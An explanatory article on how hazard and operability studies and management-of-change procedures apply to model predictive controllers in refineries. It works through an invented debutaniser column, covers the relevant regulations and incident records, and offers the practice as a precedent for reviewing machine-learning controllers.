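# Hazard reviews of model predictive control projects and what they offer machine-learning controllers

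## What a predictive controller does and what a hazard review asks

In model predictive control, a computer runs an industrial process using a mathematical model of the plant. It forecasts how temperatures, pressures and product qualities will respond to the next few adjustments, and picks the adjustments with the best forecast. *A survey of industrial model predictive control technology* (Qin and Badgwell, 2003) reports that engineers at Shell Oil had a first application running in 1973. Qin and Badgwell's later entry in the Encyclopedia of Systems and Control puts the number of applications worldwide in 2003 at about 4,500, most of them in refineries and chemical plants.

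A hazard review is a structured meeting or series of meetings in which people who know a plant work out how it could go wrong, usually before they build or change something. Switching on a predictive controller is such a change, because a program then moves setpoints that operators used to move by hand. Engineers now also build controllers whose decision rule or plant model comes from machine learning, and earlier hazard reviews of predictive controllers are an obvious precedent for reviewing them.

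### The layers of a plant

A refinery has layers of control. The bottom layer is the field instruments, which are the sensors that measure flow, temperature, pressure and level, and the valves that change them. A single predictive control application may depend on dozens or even hundreds of these inputs and outputs, according to a 2018 article from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE). The next layer, the base control system, runs the plant's ordinary loops, each of which compares one measurement with its setpoint and adjusts a valve several times a second.

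The predictive controller works above those loops, running about once a minute and covering a whole processing unit. It usually writes new setpoints to the loops rather than moving the valves directly. Siemens' *Configuration of the MPC10x10 for Tennessee Eastman Benchmark Process* (2014) shows this arrangement on a simulated chemical plant, where one predictive controller manages five controlled variables by adjusting the setpoints of six basic loops. The simulated reactor can run away because its reaction gives off heat, which speeds the reaction up. The basic loops must hold the reactor steady before anyone can collect the data for the predictive model.

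A plant-wide optimiser above the predictive controller calculates the most profitable settings for each unit. Qin and Badgwell show it running daily, with a local optimiser for each unit running hourly between it and the controller.

The safety instrumented system is separate from this stack of ordinary controls. It detects dangerous conditions and brings the equipment to a safe state, whatever the ordinary controls are doing. The *HAZOP Guidelines* (2011) from the New South Wales Department of Planning in Australia give the example of a pressure sensor that opens a relief device before the pressure becomes dangerous. They also note that, unlike the ordinary controls, which daily operation tests all the time, a safety function may sit idle for long periods and then has to work.

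### An example column

The figures in this example are invented. The column is a debutaniser, which separates butane and lighter material from a gasoline-like liquid by distillation. Steam heats the reboiler at the bottom, boiling butane out of the liquid. A condenser liquefies the vapour that leaves the top, and part of that liquid, the reflux, flows back down the column.

| Quantity | Role | Present value | Limits |
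| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Steam to the reboiler | Manipulated variable | 12 t/h | 8 to 14 t/h |
| Reflux | Manipulated variable | 50 t/h | 40 to 60 t/h |
| Butane in the bottom product | Controlled variable | 0.8% | Maximum 1.0% |
| Top pressure | Controlled variable | Below 950 kPa | Operator limit 950 kPa, alarm 1,000, trip 1,100, relief valve 1,200 |

Each extra tonne per hour of steam lowers the butane in the bottom product by 0.25 percentage points, while each extra tonne per hour of reflux raises it by 0.02. The predictive controller is set to keep the pressure below 950 kPa. If the pressure still rises, an alarm alerts the operator at 1,000 kPa, the safety instrumented system trips the column at 1,100, and a relief valve opens at 1,200.

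The butane limit matters because the invented column sends its bottom product to atmospheric storage, as does the debutaniser in Simtronics' *Process Description*, which was written for a training simulator. An atmospheric tank holds liquid at roughly the pressure of the surrounding air. Pure butane boils at that pressure at around the freezing point of water, so even a small amount dissolved in gasoline raises the vapour pressure of the mixture. If there is too much butane, flammable vapour comes off faster than the tank's roof and vents can contain.

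The US Chemical Safety Board's investigation report, *Storage Tank Fire at Intercontinental Terminals Company, LLC (ITC) Terminal* (2023), explains that companies blend butane into naphtha because butane is cheaper, and that vapour pressure limits cap how much they may add. The US Code of Federal Regulations' *Standard for volatile organic compounds (VOC)*, an air-pollution rule, lists a floating roof among the options for liquids whose vapour pressure in storage stays below 76.6 kPa, about three quarters of atmospheric pressure. There are fewer records of what happens to a floating roof when lighter material gets in. *Atmospheric Storage Tank Gassing*, a 2004 enquiry circulated by JOIFF, an association of industrial emergency responders, named leaking seals, a tilted or sunken roof and fire as possible consequences, but its writer was asking colleagues for real cases.

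The fire that the CSB investigated at Deer Park, Texas, in March 2019 began with a failed pump seal, not with excess butane. The pump stood beside an 80,000-barrel atmospheric tank of naphtha and butane, and the escaping mixture ignited after about half an hour. Nobody was hurt, but the fire burned for three days and destroyed fifteen tanks, which gives a sense of how much damage such a liquid can do once it escapes.

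### One control cycle

Badgwell and Qin summarize the controller's calculation as three questions: where the process is heading, where it should go, and which adjustments will take it there. The controller repeats the calculation every cycle.

The controller starts by reading all its variables, along with a status flag for each sensor and each basic loop. If a loop's valve is already fully open or fully shut, the controller may move that loop's setpoint in one direction only. If an operator has taken over the loop, the controller stops moving the setpoint and treats it as a disturbance variable.

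Next comes the forecast. In one common form of model, for one setpoint u and one controlled variable y, it is a weighted sum of past and planned moves:

```
y(k+j) = s₁·Δu(k+j−1) + s₂·Δu(k+j−2) + … + s_N·u(k+j−N)
```

Here k is the present cycle, j counts cycles ahead, and Δu is a change in the setpoint. The numbers s₁, s₂ and so on record how much of a move's effect has appeared after one cycle, after two, and so on up to N, when the effect is complete. Engineers obtain them from a step test, in which they move the setpoints on purpose and log the response. With several setpoints the effects add up. Once the invented column has settled, the whole model for butane comes down to one line:

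```
change in butane = −0.25 × change in steam + 0.02 × change in reflux
```

No model is exact, so the controller compares its forecast for the present moment with the actual reading and adds the difference to every future value:

```
b(k) = measured y(k) − predicted y(k)
ŷ(k+j) = y(k+j) + b(k)
```

Suppose the model predicts 0.80% butane and the analyser reads 0.85%. Then b is 0.05, and the whole forecast moves up by 0.05. The method assumes that whatever caused the error will continue unchanged. For a stable process, this correction is enough to remove any lasting offset, even if the model is somewhat wrong, although Qin and Badgwell note that it makes the controller slow to reject disturbances that enter on the input side of the process. The correction also assumes the reading is accurate. If the model was right and the analyser wrong, it shifts a correct forecast by the analyser's error.

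The controller then looks for the best steady state within the limits. Suppose that steam is the only cost, and go back to a true reading of 0.8%. There are 0.2 percentage points of room below the butane limit. With reflux held at 50 t/h, the controller can spend that room on a steam cut of 0.8 t/h, down to 11.2. It can do better by moving both. Cutting reflux to its minimum of 40 t/h lowers butane by another 0.2 points, which pays for a further 0.8 t/h of steam. The target becomes 10.4 t/h of steam and 40 t/h of reflux, with butane at exactly 1.0%. (A real column would also have a purity limit on the top product, which would probably stop the reflux sooner.)

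That answer is at a corner, with reflux at its minimum and butane at its maximum. When the cost and the limits are all straight lines, as here, an optimum can always be found at a corner. Qin and Badgwell describe this as normal for process plants, whose most economical operating point often lies where constraints meet.

The last calculation is the route to the target. Nearly all the commercial products that Qin and Badgwell surveyed choose the coming moves by minimising something close to this:

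```
Σ [ Q·(ŷ(k+j) − yˢ)² + T·ε(j)² ]  +  Σ [ R·(u(k+j) − uˢ)² + S·Δu(k+j)² ]

subject to   yₘᵢₙ − ε(j) ≤ ŷ(k+j) ≤ yₘₐₓ + ε(j),   ε(j) ≥ 0
             uₘᵢₙ ≤ u(k+j) ≤ uₘₐₓ
             −Δₘₐₓ ≤ Δu(k+j) ≤ Δₘₐₓ
```

The first sum runs over the forecast period and the second over the shorter period for which the controller plans moves. The values yˢ and uˢ are the steady-state targets just found. Engineers choose the weights Q, T, R and S, which determine how the controller trades one aim against another. A large S, for instance, makes the moves small and gradual. The term ε(j) is the amount by which the forecast breaks a limit on a controlled variable. The controller may break such a limit, with a penalty, because after a large disturbance there may be no set of moves that respects it. The limits on the setpoints have no such term, so they hold absolutely. In the invented column, the 14 t/h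 ceiling on steam is therefore firm, but the 1.0% ceiling on butane is a strong preference, which matters if anyone wants to call it a safety limit.

The controller sends only the first planned move to the base control system. A minute later it discards the rest of the plan, takes new measurements from the plant and repeats the calculation.

### HAZOP and management of change

Hazard reviews in these industries usually take the form of a hazard and operability study, or HAZOP. As the NSW Department of Planning describes it, five to eight people, including designers and the staff who run the plant, go through the drawings line by line under an experienced, independent chair. Someone states what each part is intended to do, for example that the bottom product leaves the column with no more than 1.0% butane. The chair applies a guide word such as "more" to get a deviation, in this case more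 butane. The team looks for causes, such as a sticking steam valve or a loss of steam pressure, and traces the consequences through to vapour at the tank. It then lists the existing safeguards and, if they seem inadequate, records an action and the person responsible for it. The team meets to find problems and can work out solutions later. The department's guidelines recommend recording the safeguards even when the team wants no action, so that nobody later removes one out of ignorance. They also describe a variant for computer-based control and protective systems, the computer HAZOP (CHAZOP), also known as control HAZOP.

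A HAZOP is only as useful as the follow-up to its actions. In 2014, five years before the Deer Park fire, a hazard review team recommended gas detectors near the tank. According to the CSB, the company neither installed them nor recorded why not. Nothing detected the leak during the half hour before it ignited.

Management of change is the procedure that should bring a modification to such a review. Before anyone alters the plant, someone describes the change in writing, people with the right knowledge assess its hazards, and a person with authority approves it. Someone must then update the drawings, procedures and training. The Deer Park company used the procedure for the butane injection line it added to the tank, and completed a safety review before starting it up. On 24 July 1994, an explosion struck the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales. *The explosion and fires at the Texaco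 Refinery, Milford Haven*, from Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), lists among the failures a plant modification that nobody had assessed for its consequences and a control valve that was shut while the control system showed it open. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre identifies that valve as the outlet of a debutaniser. Liquid kept flowing into a vessel that could not empty, until it overwhelmed the flare system and about 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons escaped. The Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE) concluded that every plant modification, including emergency ones, should go through a formal hazard analysis.

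### Several setpoints at once, close to the limits

A predictive controller makes money by running a plant close to its constraints. Steadier control brings little profit by itself, but it makes this possible. Boder, in *Switching off*, says the controller keeps the process closer to the constraints, minute after minute, than the best operator could. Coker (2012), writing in *APC2* from BP's Texas City refinery, describes large controllers that drive a unit to the most economical combination of constraints. On the invented column, the operators' settings left room to lose 0.8 t/h of steam before the butane passed 1.0%. At the controller's target, any loss of steam puts the product over that limit.

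The moves also depend on one another. Steam at 10.4 t/h is acceptable only because reflux has come down to 40. If the reflux valve sticks and the flow stays at 50 while steam still drops to 10.4, butane settles at 1.2%. The error correction should raise the steam again before then, if the butane reading is accurate and arrives in time. This example is inferred from invented numbers, not from a plant incident, but the arithmetic is the same for any controller of this type. A team that studied the steam and reflux loops separately could pass both and miss this case, because each setpoint would stay within its own limits.

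## What is on record about hazard reviews of predictive controllers

A team that studied the steam and reflux loops together might catch the fault that separate studies miss. It is hard to tell whether any team has done this before switching on a predictive controller, because no worksheet from such a review appears to be public. But engineers have published advice on reviewing control computers in general since about 1990, and most of it would fit a predictive controller with small changes.

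### ICI's checklist and what followed

HAZOP began at the British chemical company ICI. Crawley (2018), in *HAZOP, Yesterday, Today, Tomorrow*, dates it to the design of a phenol plant in 1964 and a full trial on a boiler plant in 1968. ICI had been building much bigger plants, but one xylene plant took about three years to reach full capacity, and the company abandoned a vinyl acetate plant within six months of starting it up. Engineers developed HAZOP for large continuous plants running at steady state, so the method suits a pipe or a pump better than a predictive controller, whose mistakes can develop over many cycles.

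ICI later had a review for control computers too. In *The Principled Design of Computer System Safety Analyses*, Pumfrey (1999) explains that the review, which ICI called a control HAZOP, was really a checklist. The questions came from the company's large database of incidents and accidents, and reviewers answered every section that applied to the system. From 1988 ICI used the checklist on all new computerised controls at its sites, including programmable logic controllers, the small industrial computers that run sequences and interlocks. This is the clearest public evidence of a company routinely reviewing its control computers. Read literally, the rule would have covered a predictive controller that came with a new computer, but perhaps not one that ICI installed as a program on an existing computer.

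A checklist built from past incidents is good at preventing repeats but less useful for failures that have not happened yet. Pumfrey also found ICI's questions, on matters such as power supply and control of the program code, too general for a close analysis of what a computer might do wrong.

Other engineers adapted HAZOP itself. Pumfrey credits a 1992 paper by J. V. Earthy with first suggesting this outside ICI, though the paper proposed no guide words. That date looks too late, because the NSW Department of Planning cites a three-stage scheme that Pitblado and others proposed in 1989 and a 1991 report that P. Andow wrote under contract to HSE, *Guidance on HAZOP procedures for computer-controlled plants*. In the United States, Kaiser, Bearrow and colleagues (1994) presented *Hazop Techniques For Computer Based Control Systems* at a symposium on process plant safety.

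Pumfrey describes a version of Burns and Pitblado's three-stage scheme. The team first does a conventional HAZOP of the plant. It then studies the control computer, applying the words "no", "more", "less" and "wrong" to signals and actions. Finally, it studies what information operators receive and what they do with it.

The entries below, which are invented like the column, show how the second stage might go for the steam setpoint after the predictive controller has reached its target of 10.4 t/h of steam and 40 t/h of reflux.

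| Guide word | What happens to the steam setpoint | Butane once the column settles |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No | The controller stops writing, and the loop holds 10.4 t/h | 1.0%, with nothing to correct it if conditions change |
| More | It rises to 14 t/h | 0.1% |
| Less | It falls to 8 t/h | 1.6% |
| Wrong | It falls to 9.6 t/h because the analyser reads 0.2 points too low | 1.2% |

"Less" gives the worst number, but "wrong" is probably the hardest to notice, because the steam is well inside its limits and the operator's screen shows butane at exactly 1.0%. To find that case, the team has to look inside the controller and see that the steam setpoint depends on the analyser. Pumfrey could not tell whether Burns and Pitblado wanted teams to examine signals inside the computer or only those that enter and leave it. The difference hardly matters for a simple level loop, with one reading in and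 one valve position out. But a predictive controller may calculate each setpoint from dozens of readings, so a team that examines only the signals entering and leaving the computer will miss most of the causes of "wrong".

Pumfrey also discusses a version that looks more promising here, which Chudleigh described for the firm Cambridge Consultants. It starts from data flow diagrams, which trace each piece of information from its source to where the program uses it. The team applies guide words to the processing steps and the flows between them. For the invented column, such a diagram would connect the butane analyser directly to the steam setpoint.

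Kletz's *Computer Control and Human Error* (1995) surveys the existing kinds of control HAZOP and then presents a new one based on an analysis of incidents, which was also ICI's starting point. Kletz's 38 years at the company may explain the similarity.

In Britain, the idea also became part of ordinary HAZOP. According to Crawley, the second edition of *HAZOP: Guide to Best Practice* (2008) added a chapter on computer-controlled processes. In the third edition this chapter became *Advanced Aspects of HAZOP Study*, which offers two levels of examination, an enhanced HAZOP and a full control HAZOP of the computer system. The chapter also explains why the second hazard study in ICI's series is needed before HAZOP, which is the third.

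### What current guidance asks for

The NSW Department of Planning tells plant managers that their HAZOP is not complete until someone has reviewed the control computers, by control HAZOP or an equivalent method. One reason is that a single failed input/output card, the circuit board through which signals pass, may disable several control and information channels at once. If the steam and reflux signals of the invented column shared a card, its failure would remove both of the controller's means of correcting the butane. The department also considers a separate study particularly valuable when a contractor supplies the instrumentation as a package. A plant that buys its predictive controller from a specialist vendor is in much the same position.

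The department wants the HAZOP done during final design, before construction. This timing is sensible for most of the control system but awkward for a predictive controller, whose model does not exist yet because engineers need a running plant for the step test. A plant owner could follow the guideline fully, include the control computers in the HAZOP, and still add the predictive controller a year later. The management of change procedure would then determine whether anyone reviews it.

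According to Primatech's *Comparison of First and Second Editions of HAZOP Application Guide, IEC 61882* (2017), the 2016 edition of this international HAZOP standard added an "enhancement" stage to the life of a system, for changes that improve performance or respond to new operating conditions. The standard recommends using HAZOP to understand a proposed change and considering the whole system, not only the part that is changing. Adding a predictive controller fits the definition of an enhancement, although this is an interpretation, and the standard is not specific to process plants.

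Primatech reports two other changes that would affect such a study. The new edition states that a HAZOP can consider only the parts that appear on the design representation, which for a process plant normally means the piping and instrumentation drawings. Those drawings would show the invented column's steam valve, its flow loop and the butane analyser, but would not normally show the controller's model or its weights. The standard also cautions that a team studying a highly interlinked system may not trace every consequence and might need a more rigorous analysis of events.

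Crawley illustrates how hard that can be with two salt-water tanks on an offshore platform. The level controller on one tank was unreliable, so the staff let the overflow pipe set the level. During an upset, water backed up into the vent that the two tanks shared, and one tank collapsed. Investigators rejected several explanations and found the cause only when they did a HAZOP on the linked drawings. Crawley thinks a HAZOP beforehand would probably have missed it, while a management of change review might have caught it. The accident involved only two tanks and no computer fault, and a predictive controller links many more variables.

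In its guidance to inspectors, HSE accepts that companies install process control mainly for economic reasons. It still expects them to identify the control system's dangerous failure modes and account for them when specifying the safety systems, because a failing controller can trigger those systems more often than their designers assumed. The guidance lists power failures, faults on input and output signals, failed processors and lost communications, all of which involve something breaking. A team that treated this list as complete would miss the analyser that reads 0.2 points low, because its reading is within range and the controller is working as designed. The wider instruction to identify dangerous failure modes would cover it.

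HSE also asks that the control system prevent or verify any operator command that might place a demand on the protective system. A predictive controller issues the same commands without an operator, so it seems reasonable to check them in the same way, although the guidance is about operators.

Love's advice in *Safety and Computer Control*, a late-1980s paper on batch plants, needs some adapting for predictive controllers. Love stressed that HAZOP teams examine the documentation, not the software. They review the piping drawings and the sequence flow diagrams, which chart the program's steps. Love estimated that 60 to 80% of those diagrams deal with safety functions and recovery from abnormal conditions. The team may need to meet again before anyone alters the program if the functional specification changes, but not if an engineer is only correcting a programming mistake and the specification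 stays the same.

A predictive controller has no such sequence to chart. Much of its behaviour depends on numbers such as the step responses, weights and limits. An engineer can change any of these without changing the program, and under Love's rule the change would go back to the team only if the specification included them. The obvious remedy is to include them and give the team a copy of the specification. This is an inference from Love's rule, which predates widespread use of predictive control outside refineries.

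Companies may not do all of this in practice. Freeman (2001), in *Process hazard analyses of control and instrument systems*, observed that typical hazard analyses look at deviations in flow, temperature and pressure, and usually consider control system failures only indirectly. For example, the team asks what happens if there is too little steam and lists "controller fault" as one possible cause. That is enough to check whether the safeguards can cope with too little steam, but it does not reveal the combined steam and reflux fault, because the worksheet has a separate row for each.

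### Evidence on predictive controllers in particular

A requirement for hazard reviews would most likely appear in the American Petroleum Institute's *Guide to Advanced Control Systems* (2013), which the institute reconfirmed in April 2024. The 53-page guide describes common practice in finding and justifying opportunities for advanced control, running the projects, and implementing and maintaining the results. None of its eight chapters has "hazard" or "safety" in its title, though one covers projects and another covers design considerations. A chapter could still include a hazard review as a step, so the titles are only weak evidence that the industry treats the subject as minor.

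In a paper with a similar emphasis from the engineering contractor KBR, Felorzabihi, Jones and Vazquez-Esparragoza (2016) set out a design basis for predictive control in a typical refinery and briefly survey the benefits, to give everyone on a project a common understanding. They highlight better use of equipment and lower energy consumption. Companies buy predictive controllers for these benefits, so it is natural for a design basis to begin with them.

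No public company standard, tender specification or conference paper appears to require a hazard review of a predictive controller or to describe one from start to finish. It is therefore unclear who would call for the review, who would attend and when in the project it would happen. Likely places to find more are the second edition of the book on safe automation from the Center for Chemical Process Safety, an industry body within AIChE, and Myke King's textbook on process control.

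Companies may be doing these reviews without publishing them. A HAZOP worksheet lists the ways a particular plant could hurt people, and Crawley points out that the actions it records could become discoverable, meaning that a court could order the company to hand them over after an accident. Few companies would publish such a document. A review may also be only a page attached to a management of change form, which is too little for a conference paper. Or some plants may do nothing beyond the vendor's acceptance tests. We can't tell from the public record which of these is happening.

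It helps to separate the review steps that a document asks for, those that someone has reported doing, and those that we can only infer from more general advice.

| Step | Level of support | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Review the plant's control computers as part of its HAZOP | Document | NSW Department of Planning |
| Work out the control system's dangerous failure modes | Document | HSE |
| Study a change for its effects on the whole system | Document | IEC 61882, as Primatech reports it |
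| Put every new control computer through a checklist | Reported practice | ICI, as Pumfrey describes it |
| Hold a hazard review before switching on a predictive controller | Inference | All of the above |
| Apply guide words to the controller's model, weights and limits | Inference | Burns and Pitblado's second stage, with Love's rule on documentation |

The term "document" covers guidance that varies in how binding it is. The NSW guideline, for example, is advisory, but planning authorities there can require a HAZOP as a condition of consent for a new plant.

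### Incidents

Love wrote in the late 1980s that no major incident had yet been directly attributable to computer control. By then ICI had collected enough incidents to build a checklist from them. Both can be true because Love counted only disasters on the scale of Flixborough and Bhopal, while a company's own database includes small events and near misses. But an outsider with only the public record would have concluded that control computers hardly ever went wrong.

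Kletz made many of the smaller events public. Some were faults in equipment or software. In others, designers had treated the computer as a black box or misjudged how operators would respond to it, or someone had changed data or a program without telling the operators. In one case from ICI's safety literature, a power failure caused a computer to print a long list of alarms. The designers had assumed the operator would immediately trip the plant, but the operator watched the list print and wondered what to do. Most of the examples in the book's final chapter, on why computerised systems fail, caused no safety problem because the systems had no safety role.

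All of these cases, like the Milford Haven explosion, concern conventional control computers. A predictive controller that received the false signal from the shut debutaniser valve at Milford Haven would have planned its moves as if the valve were open, but no predictive controller caused any of the failures already described there. There appears to be no public investigation of an accident in which a predictive controller played a part.

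This is weaker evidence of safety than it sounds. If a predictive controller on the invented column drove the pressure up, the alarm or the trip would normally stop the rise. The company would lose some production and perhaps write an internal report, and no public body would investigate. If the trip also failed and people were hurt, investigators would concentrate on the trip. An operator might have taken over the loops by then, so the predictive controller would be recorded as switched off at the time of the accident.

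A rough calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose that 4,500 predictive controllers, Qin and Badgwell's count for 2003, ran for ten years without appearing in a single public investigation. That is 45,000 controller-years. When a search finds no events, a common rule of thumb puts the upper limit on their rate, at 95% confidence, at three divided by the amount of experience. If only a fraction p of incidents leads to a public report that names the controller, the limit becomes:

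```
incidents per controller-year ≤ 3 / (p × 45,000)
```

If every incident came to light (p = 1), the limit would be one incident in 15,000 controller-years. If one in a hundred did, the limit would be one in 150 controller-years, or about thirty incidents a year among the 4,500 controllers. Nobody has published an estimate of p, and for the reasons above it could easily be below one in a hundred. Pumfrey similarly says that accidents in safety-critical systems generally are so rare that each is an isolated observation, and nobody can draw statistically significant conclusions from them.

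## Deciding on the review and setting it up

Too few accidents are on record to show whether a new predictive controller needs a hazard review. A company therefore has to decide based on its legal duties and what the controller could do to the process. US and British law both require the company to assess such a change before making it, but neither prescribes a method.

### What the law requires

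In the United States, the main duty comes from a workplace safety rule, section 1910.119 of title 29 of the federal code. eCFR's *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals*, current to August 2026, applies to processes with at least 10,000 pounds (about 4.5 tonnes) of flammable gas or liquid in one location, with a few exceptions. The invented column would qualify on its reflux alone, because six minutes of reflux flow comes to 5 tonnes. One exception covers flammable liquids in atmospheric tanks that stay below their boiling point without chilling. The gasoline tank might therefore fall outside the rule, but the team should still trace the butane to the tank because any excess would end up there.

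The rule requires a written management of change procedure for any change to process chemicals, technology, equipment or procedures, except a "replacement in kind", which satisfies the existing design specification. Before the change, the company must consider its technical basis, its effect on safety and health, any new operating procedures, how long it will last and who must authorise it. A predictive controller involves both computer program revisions, which a non-binding appendix lists among equipment changes, and new operating conditions that improve yield or quality, which the appendix lists among technology changes.

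A separate paragraph of the rule requires a process hazard analysis, using HAZOP, what-if questions, a checklist or another recognised method. The company must update the analysis at least every five years. The rule does not say that a change needs one, and Olsen (2021), in *Hazard Identification and Risk Assessment for Smaller Changes*, suspects that this gap encourages companies to skip the analysis for small changes. A company that skipped it could run a predictive controller for nearly five years before any hazard team considered the controller.

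The third duty is a pre-startup safety review. It applies when a modification is significant enough to change the process safety information, which includes the piping drawings, the basis of the relief system and the safe upper and lower limits for temperatures, pressures, flows and compositions. Reviewers confirm, among other things, that procedures are ready and operators trained. The rule sets the deadline at the point where hazardous chemicals enter the process, but a predictive controller starts up on a column already full of butane. The nearest equivalent, by inference, is the moment before the controller first writes to a setpoint. (The US Environmental Protection Agency has a parallel accident-prevention rule, which a 2026 proposal on govinfo would realign with this one.)

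The British counterpart, *The Control of Major Accident Hazards Regulations 2015*, is less specific. It requires a company's safety management system to include procedures for planning modifications and for systematically identifying major hazards in normal and abnormal operation, but neither clause mentions software. The Energy Institute's *Guidance on meeting expectations of EI process safety management framework element 12*, an industry document, does list software and control systems among the changes to manage. Ireland applies the same European directive, and its regulator, the HSA, publishes *Guidance on Significant Modifications*, which covers the most serious changes. For these, the company must review its safety report and notify the authority in advance. Most predictive controllers would probably not be serious enough changes to require this.

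A new predictive controller on the column is a change under any of these rules, because it writes to two setpoints, alters the operators' instructions and is meant to change the operating conditions. Adding a variable later, such as the feed flow, is also a change, because any reasonable design specification would list the controller's variables.

A new model is harder to classify, but it seems safer to treat every one as a program revision. Engineers might repeat the step test and load new numbers without changing the program, the variables or the limits. If the specification says only that the controller uses a model of the column, someone could call the new model a replacement in kind. But if the new model gave steam half its true effect on butane, the controller would respond to 0.2 points of room by cutting steam by 1.6 t/h instead of the correct 0.8 t/h. Butane would then rise toward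 1.2% until the error correction compensated.

Whether a changed limit needs a review depends on how far it moves. The appendix to the US rule lets operators work within established parameters but requires a management of change review for anything outside them. An operator can lower the butane maximum from 1.0% to 0.9% without a review, but an engineer who raises it to 1.1% needs one. If 1.0% is the documented safe limit, the plant also needs a pre-startup review before that increase.

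In practice, plants may control limits less tightly. Clarke (2019), in *Common Failures in Management of Change*, drew on nearly 25 years of visiting plants as an insurer's engineer. At most of them, staff guarded alarm settings much more closely than "integrity operating windows", the limits that protect equipment from slow damage and keep products on specification. Panel operators could often change the operating-window limits while only nominally referring the change to anyone else.

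### Whether a separate review is worth holding

An engineer could reasonably argue that the project needs only a page on the change form, not a dedicated review. The project doesn't change the trips, the relief valve or the basic loops, and a team has already studied all of them. If the controller performs badly, the operator can switch it off and run the column by hand, as before.

The trip will still act at 1,100 kPa, but it may have to act more often. For an ordinary control system, HSE's *Control systems* accepts no claimed failure rate lower than 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures an hour, or about one every eleven years. If each failure calls on a trip that fails one time in a hundred, excess pressure gets past the trip about once in 1,100 years. If running close to the pressure limit raised the calls to one a year, excess pressure would get past the same trip about once in a hundred years. HSE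 classes a safety system that is called on more than once a year as high-demand, and engineers then have to judge it by failures per hour. These thresholds need checking against current standards, because a 2007 note in HSE's *Safety report assessment guidance (Technical aspects)* warns that nobody had updated the guidance since the regime began.

The objection fails completely for butane, because the invented column has no trip on butane. It also fails for slow damage. Clarke's example is furnace tubes, which wear out far sooner if they run even slightly too hot. A predictive controller that held a furnace at its temperature limit for months could damage the tubes this way without ever coming near a trip.

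The relief valve's adequacy also depends on the assumptions used to size it. If its designer assumed less steam than the controller's ceiling of 14 t/h, the margin has shrunk even though the valve is unchanged. A basic loop that is working correctly will still follow a wrong setpoint. The original HAZOP team probably pictured an operator moving steam or reflux, not a program moving both every minute.

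The operator's ability to switch the controller off gives some protection, but HSE's typical figure for an operator failing to take the right action is one time in ten, and one in a hundred at best. Both figures apply only when something prompts the operator to act, and nothing would if the butane analyser read low. Switching off also leaves the setpoints unchanged. At 10.4 t/h of steam and 40 t/h of reflux, the column has no margin below its butane limit, and the operator has to know how to restore some. Under the appendix to the US rule, operating instructions should explain the software's logic and its relationship to the equipment, because operators may not be able to work these out for themselves.

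So there is a good case for reviewing the controller as a whole before switching it on. Experienced people disagree about how much effort that review deserves.

### Choosing a method

Clarke has seen companies require a HAZOP for every change. They built up huge backlogs, and staff began making small changes without any review. Clarke prefers to match the method to the type and complexity of the change, and found that scoring each change in points often worked better than fixed rules. Similarly, the non-binding appendix to the US rule allows a checklist when the impact is minor and well understood, and suggests a hazard evaluation for complex changes.

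Olsen objects to any system that asks people to judge the risk before deciding whether to hold a review, since the review is meant to find risks that nobody has noticed. On Olsen's screening form, people record only what is physically changing. Any process change then goes through the company's standard method, usually HAZOP, which may take less than an hour or two for a single component.

In one of Olsen's cases, the title of a change form mentioned only the replacement or upgrade of a programmable controller, but the project contained ten changes, seven of them to the process. The first reviewer found no process changes and approved it. Another engineer noticed the additional scope, and a short HAZOP then showed that one program change would completely shut a fuel gas valve that the old program had left 6% open, trapping a pocket of gas. The hazard was minor, but several other plants had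 already made the same change without anyone noticing the problem. Changes in a predictive controller project could be missed in the same way, for example if a form headed "model update" also contained new limits.

The two positions overlap, because Olsen also adjusts the team size and study length to suit the change, as long as the method stays the same. HSE's *Plant modification / Change procedures* calls for a written procedure that sets the level of HAZOP, if any, based on the extent of the change, the worst accident it could cause and any earlier HAZOPs. A competent person other than the HAZOP chair makes the decision. Olsen would distrust the worst-accident test as a guess made too early, but engineers can calculate part of the answer for a predictive controller. In the invented column, for example, butane would reach 2.0% with steam at its minimum and reflux at its maximum, and this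 figure doesn't depend on an estimate of likelihood.

Laughland (2018), in *Practical experience with Management of Change*, reports that audits often found a lack of guidance on when to hold a hazard study and when to use a method other than HAZOP. The four methods below are the realistic choices for a predictive controller. The times are estimates for the invented column.

| Method | Effort | Likely to find | Likely to miss |
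| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Management of change checklist | Two people, under an hour | Missing procedures, training or drawings | Anything nobody put on the list |
| What-if session | Small team, half a day | Faults that someone in the room has met before | Combinations that nobody thinks to ask about |
| Review of differences from the last HAZOP | Small team, half a day | New causes of known hazards, weakened safeguards | Hazards that the old study never considered |
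| Full control HAZOP | Full team, about a day | Wrong readings, combined moves, bad priorities | Faults that the documents do not show |

What-if sessions and HAZOPs are already common for ordinary changes, according to CEP Magazine's *Understand Process Hazards to Manage Change Safely*. The IChemE Safety Centre's *Effective revalidation of risk assessments* (2024) describes a "Delta HAZOP", which reviews differences from the last HAZOP to find changes that have accumulated over the years. It uses no guide words, needs a good earlier HAZOP based on operating experience, and does not replace management of change. After a significant change, the centre recommends repeating the full HAZOP. A Delta HAZOP is therefore more useful for revalidating a controller that has run for some years than for reviewing one being added to an old plant.

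A simpler version does help with a new controller. Olsen suggests marking up the existing HAZOP worksheets by hand, which needs no special software. The team can go through each row and ask whether the controller adds a cause or weakens a safeguard. Under "less steam", for instance, the worksheet might list the operator's monitoring of butane as a safeguard. That safeguard is weaker once the controller has taken over the task and the operator has other things to watch.

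The control HAZOP takes longer for larger controllers. Suppose the team applies four guide words to each variable, adds fifteen entries for the controller's functions, and takes ten minutes per entry. The column, with four variables, would need 31 entries, or about five hours. A controller with seventy variables would need 295 entries, or about 49 hours. Clarke's clients could not keep up with studies of that sort. For a controller that large, the team would have to group similar variables and spend most of its time on those that can reach a hazard.

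For a new controller, it is probably worth spending a day on a control HAZOP with the old worksheets at hand. An added variable needs only Olsen's hour or two, covering that variable and the functions that use it. A new model could go through a what-if session that compares the old and new numbers, with a longer study if any effect has changed direction. A limit that moves outside its documented range warrants a short HAZOP, even though only one number has changed. All of this is inferred from general guidance on plant changes.

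### People, documents and timing

The US rule requires the hazard analysis team to have expertise in engineering and operations, at least one employee who knows the process, and one member who knows the method. The international HAZOP standard, as the IChemE Safety Centre summarises it, adds a leader, a recorder, a designer, a user, a maintainer and specialists as needed. For the column, the team might consist of a leader from outside the project, a recorder, the engineer who built the controller, a panel operator, the column's process engineer, an instrument technician who looks after the butane analyser, and someone responsible for the trips. Clarke would also invite an inspection engineer, who is most likely to ask about slow damage.

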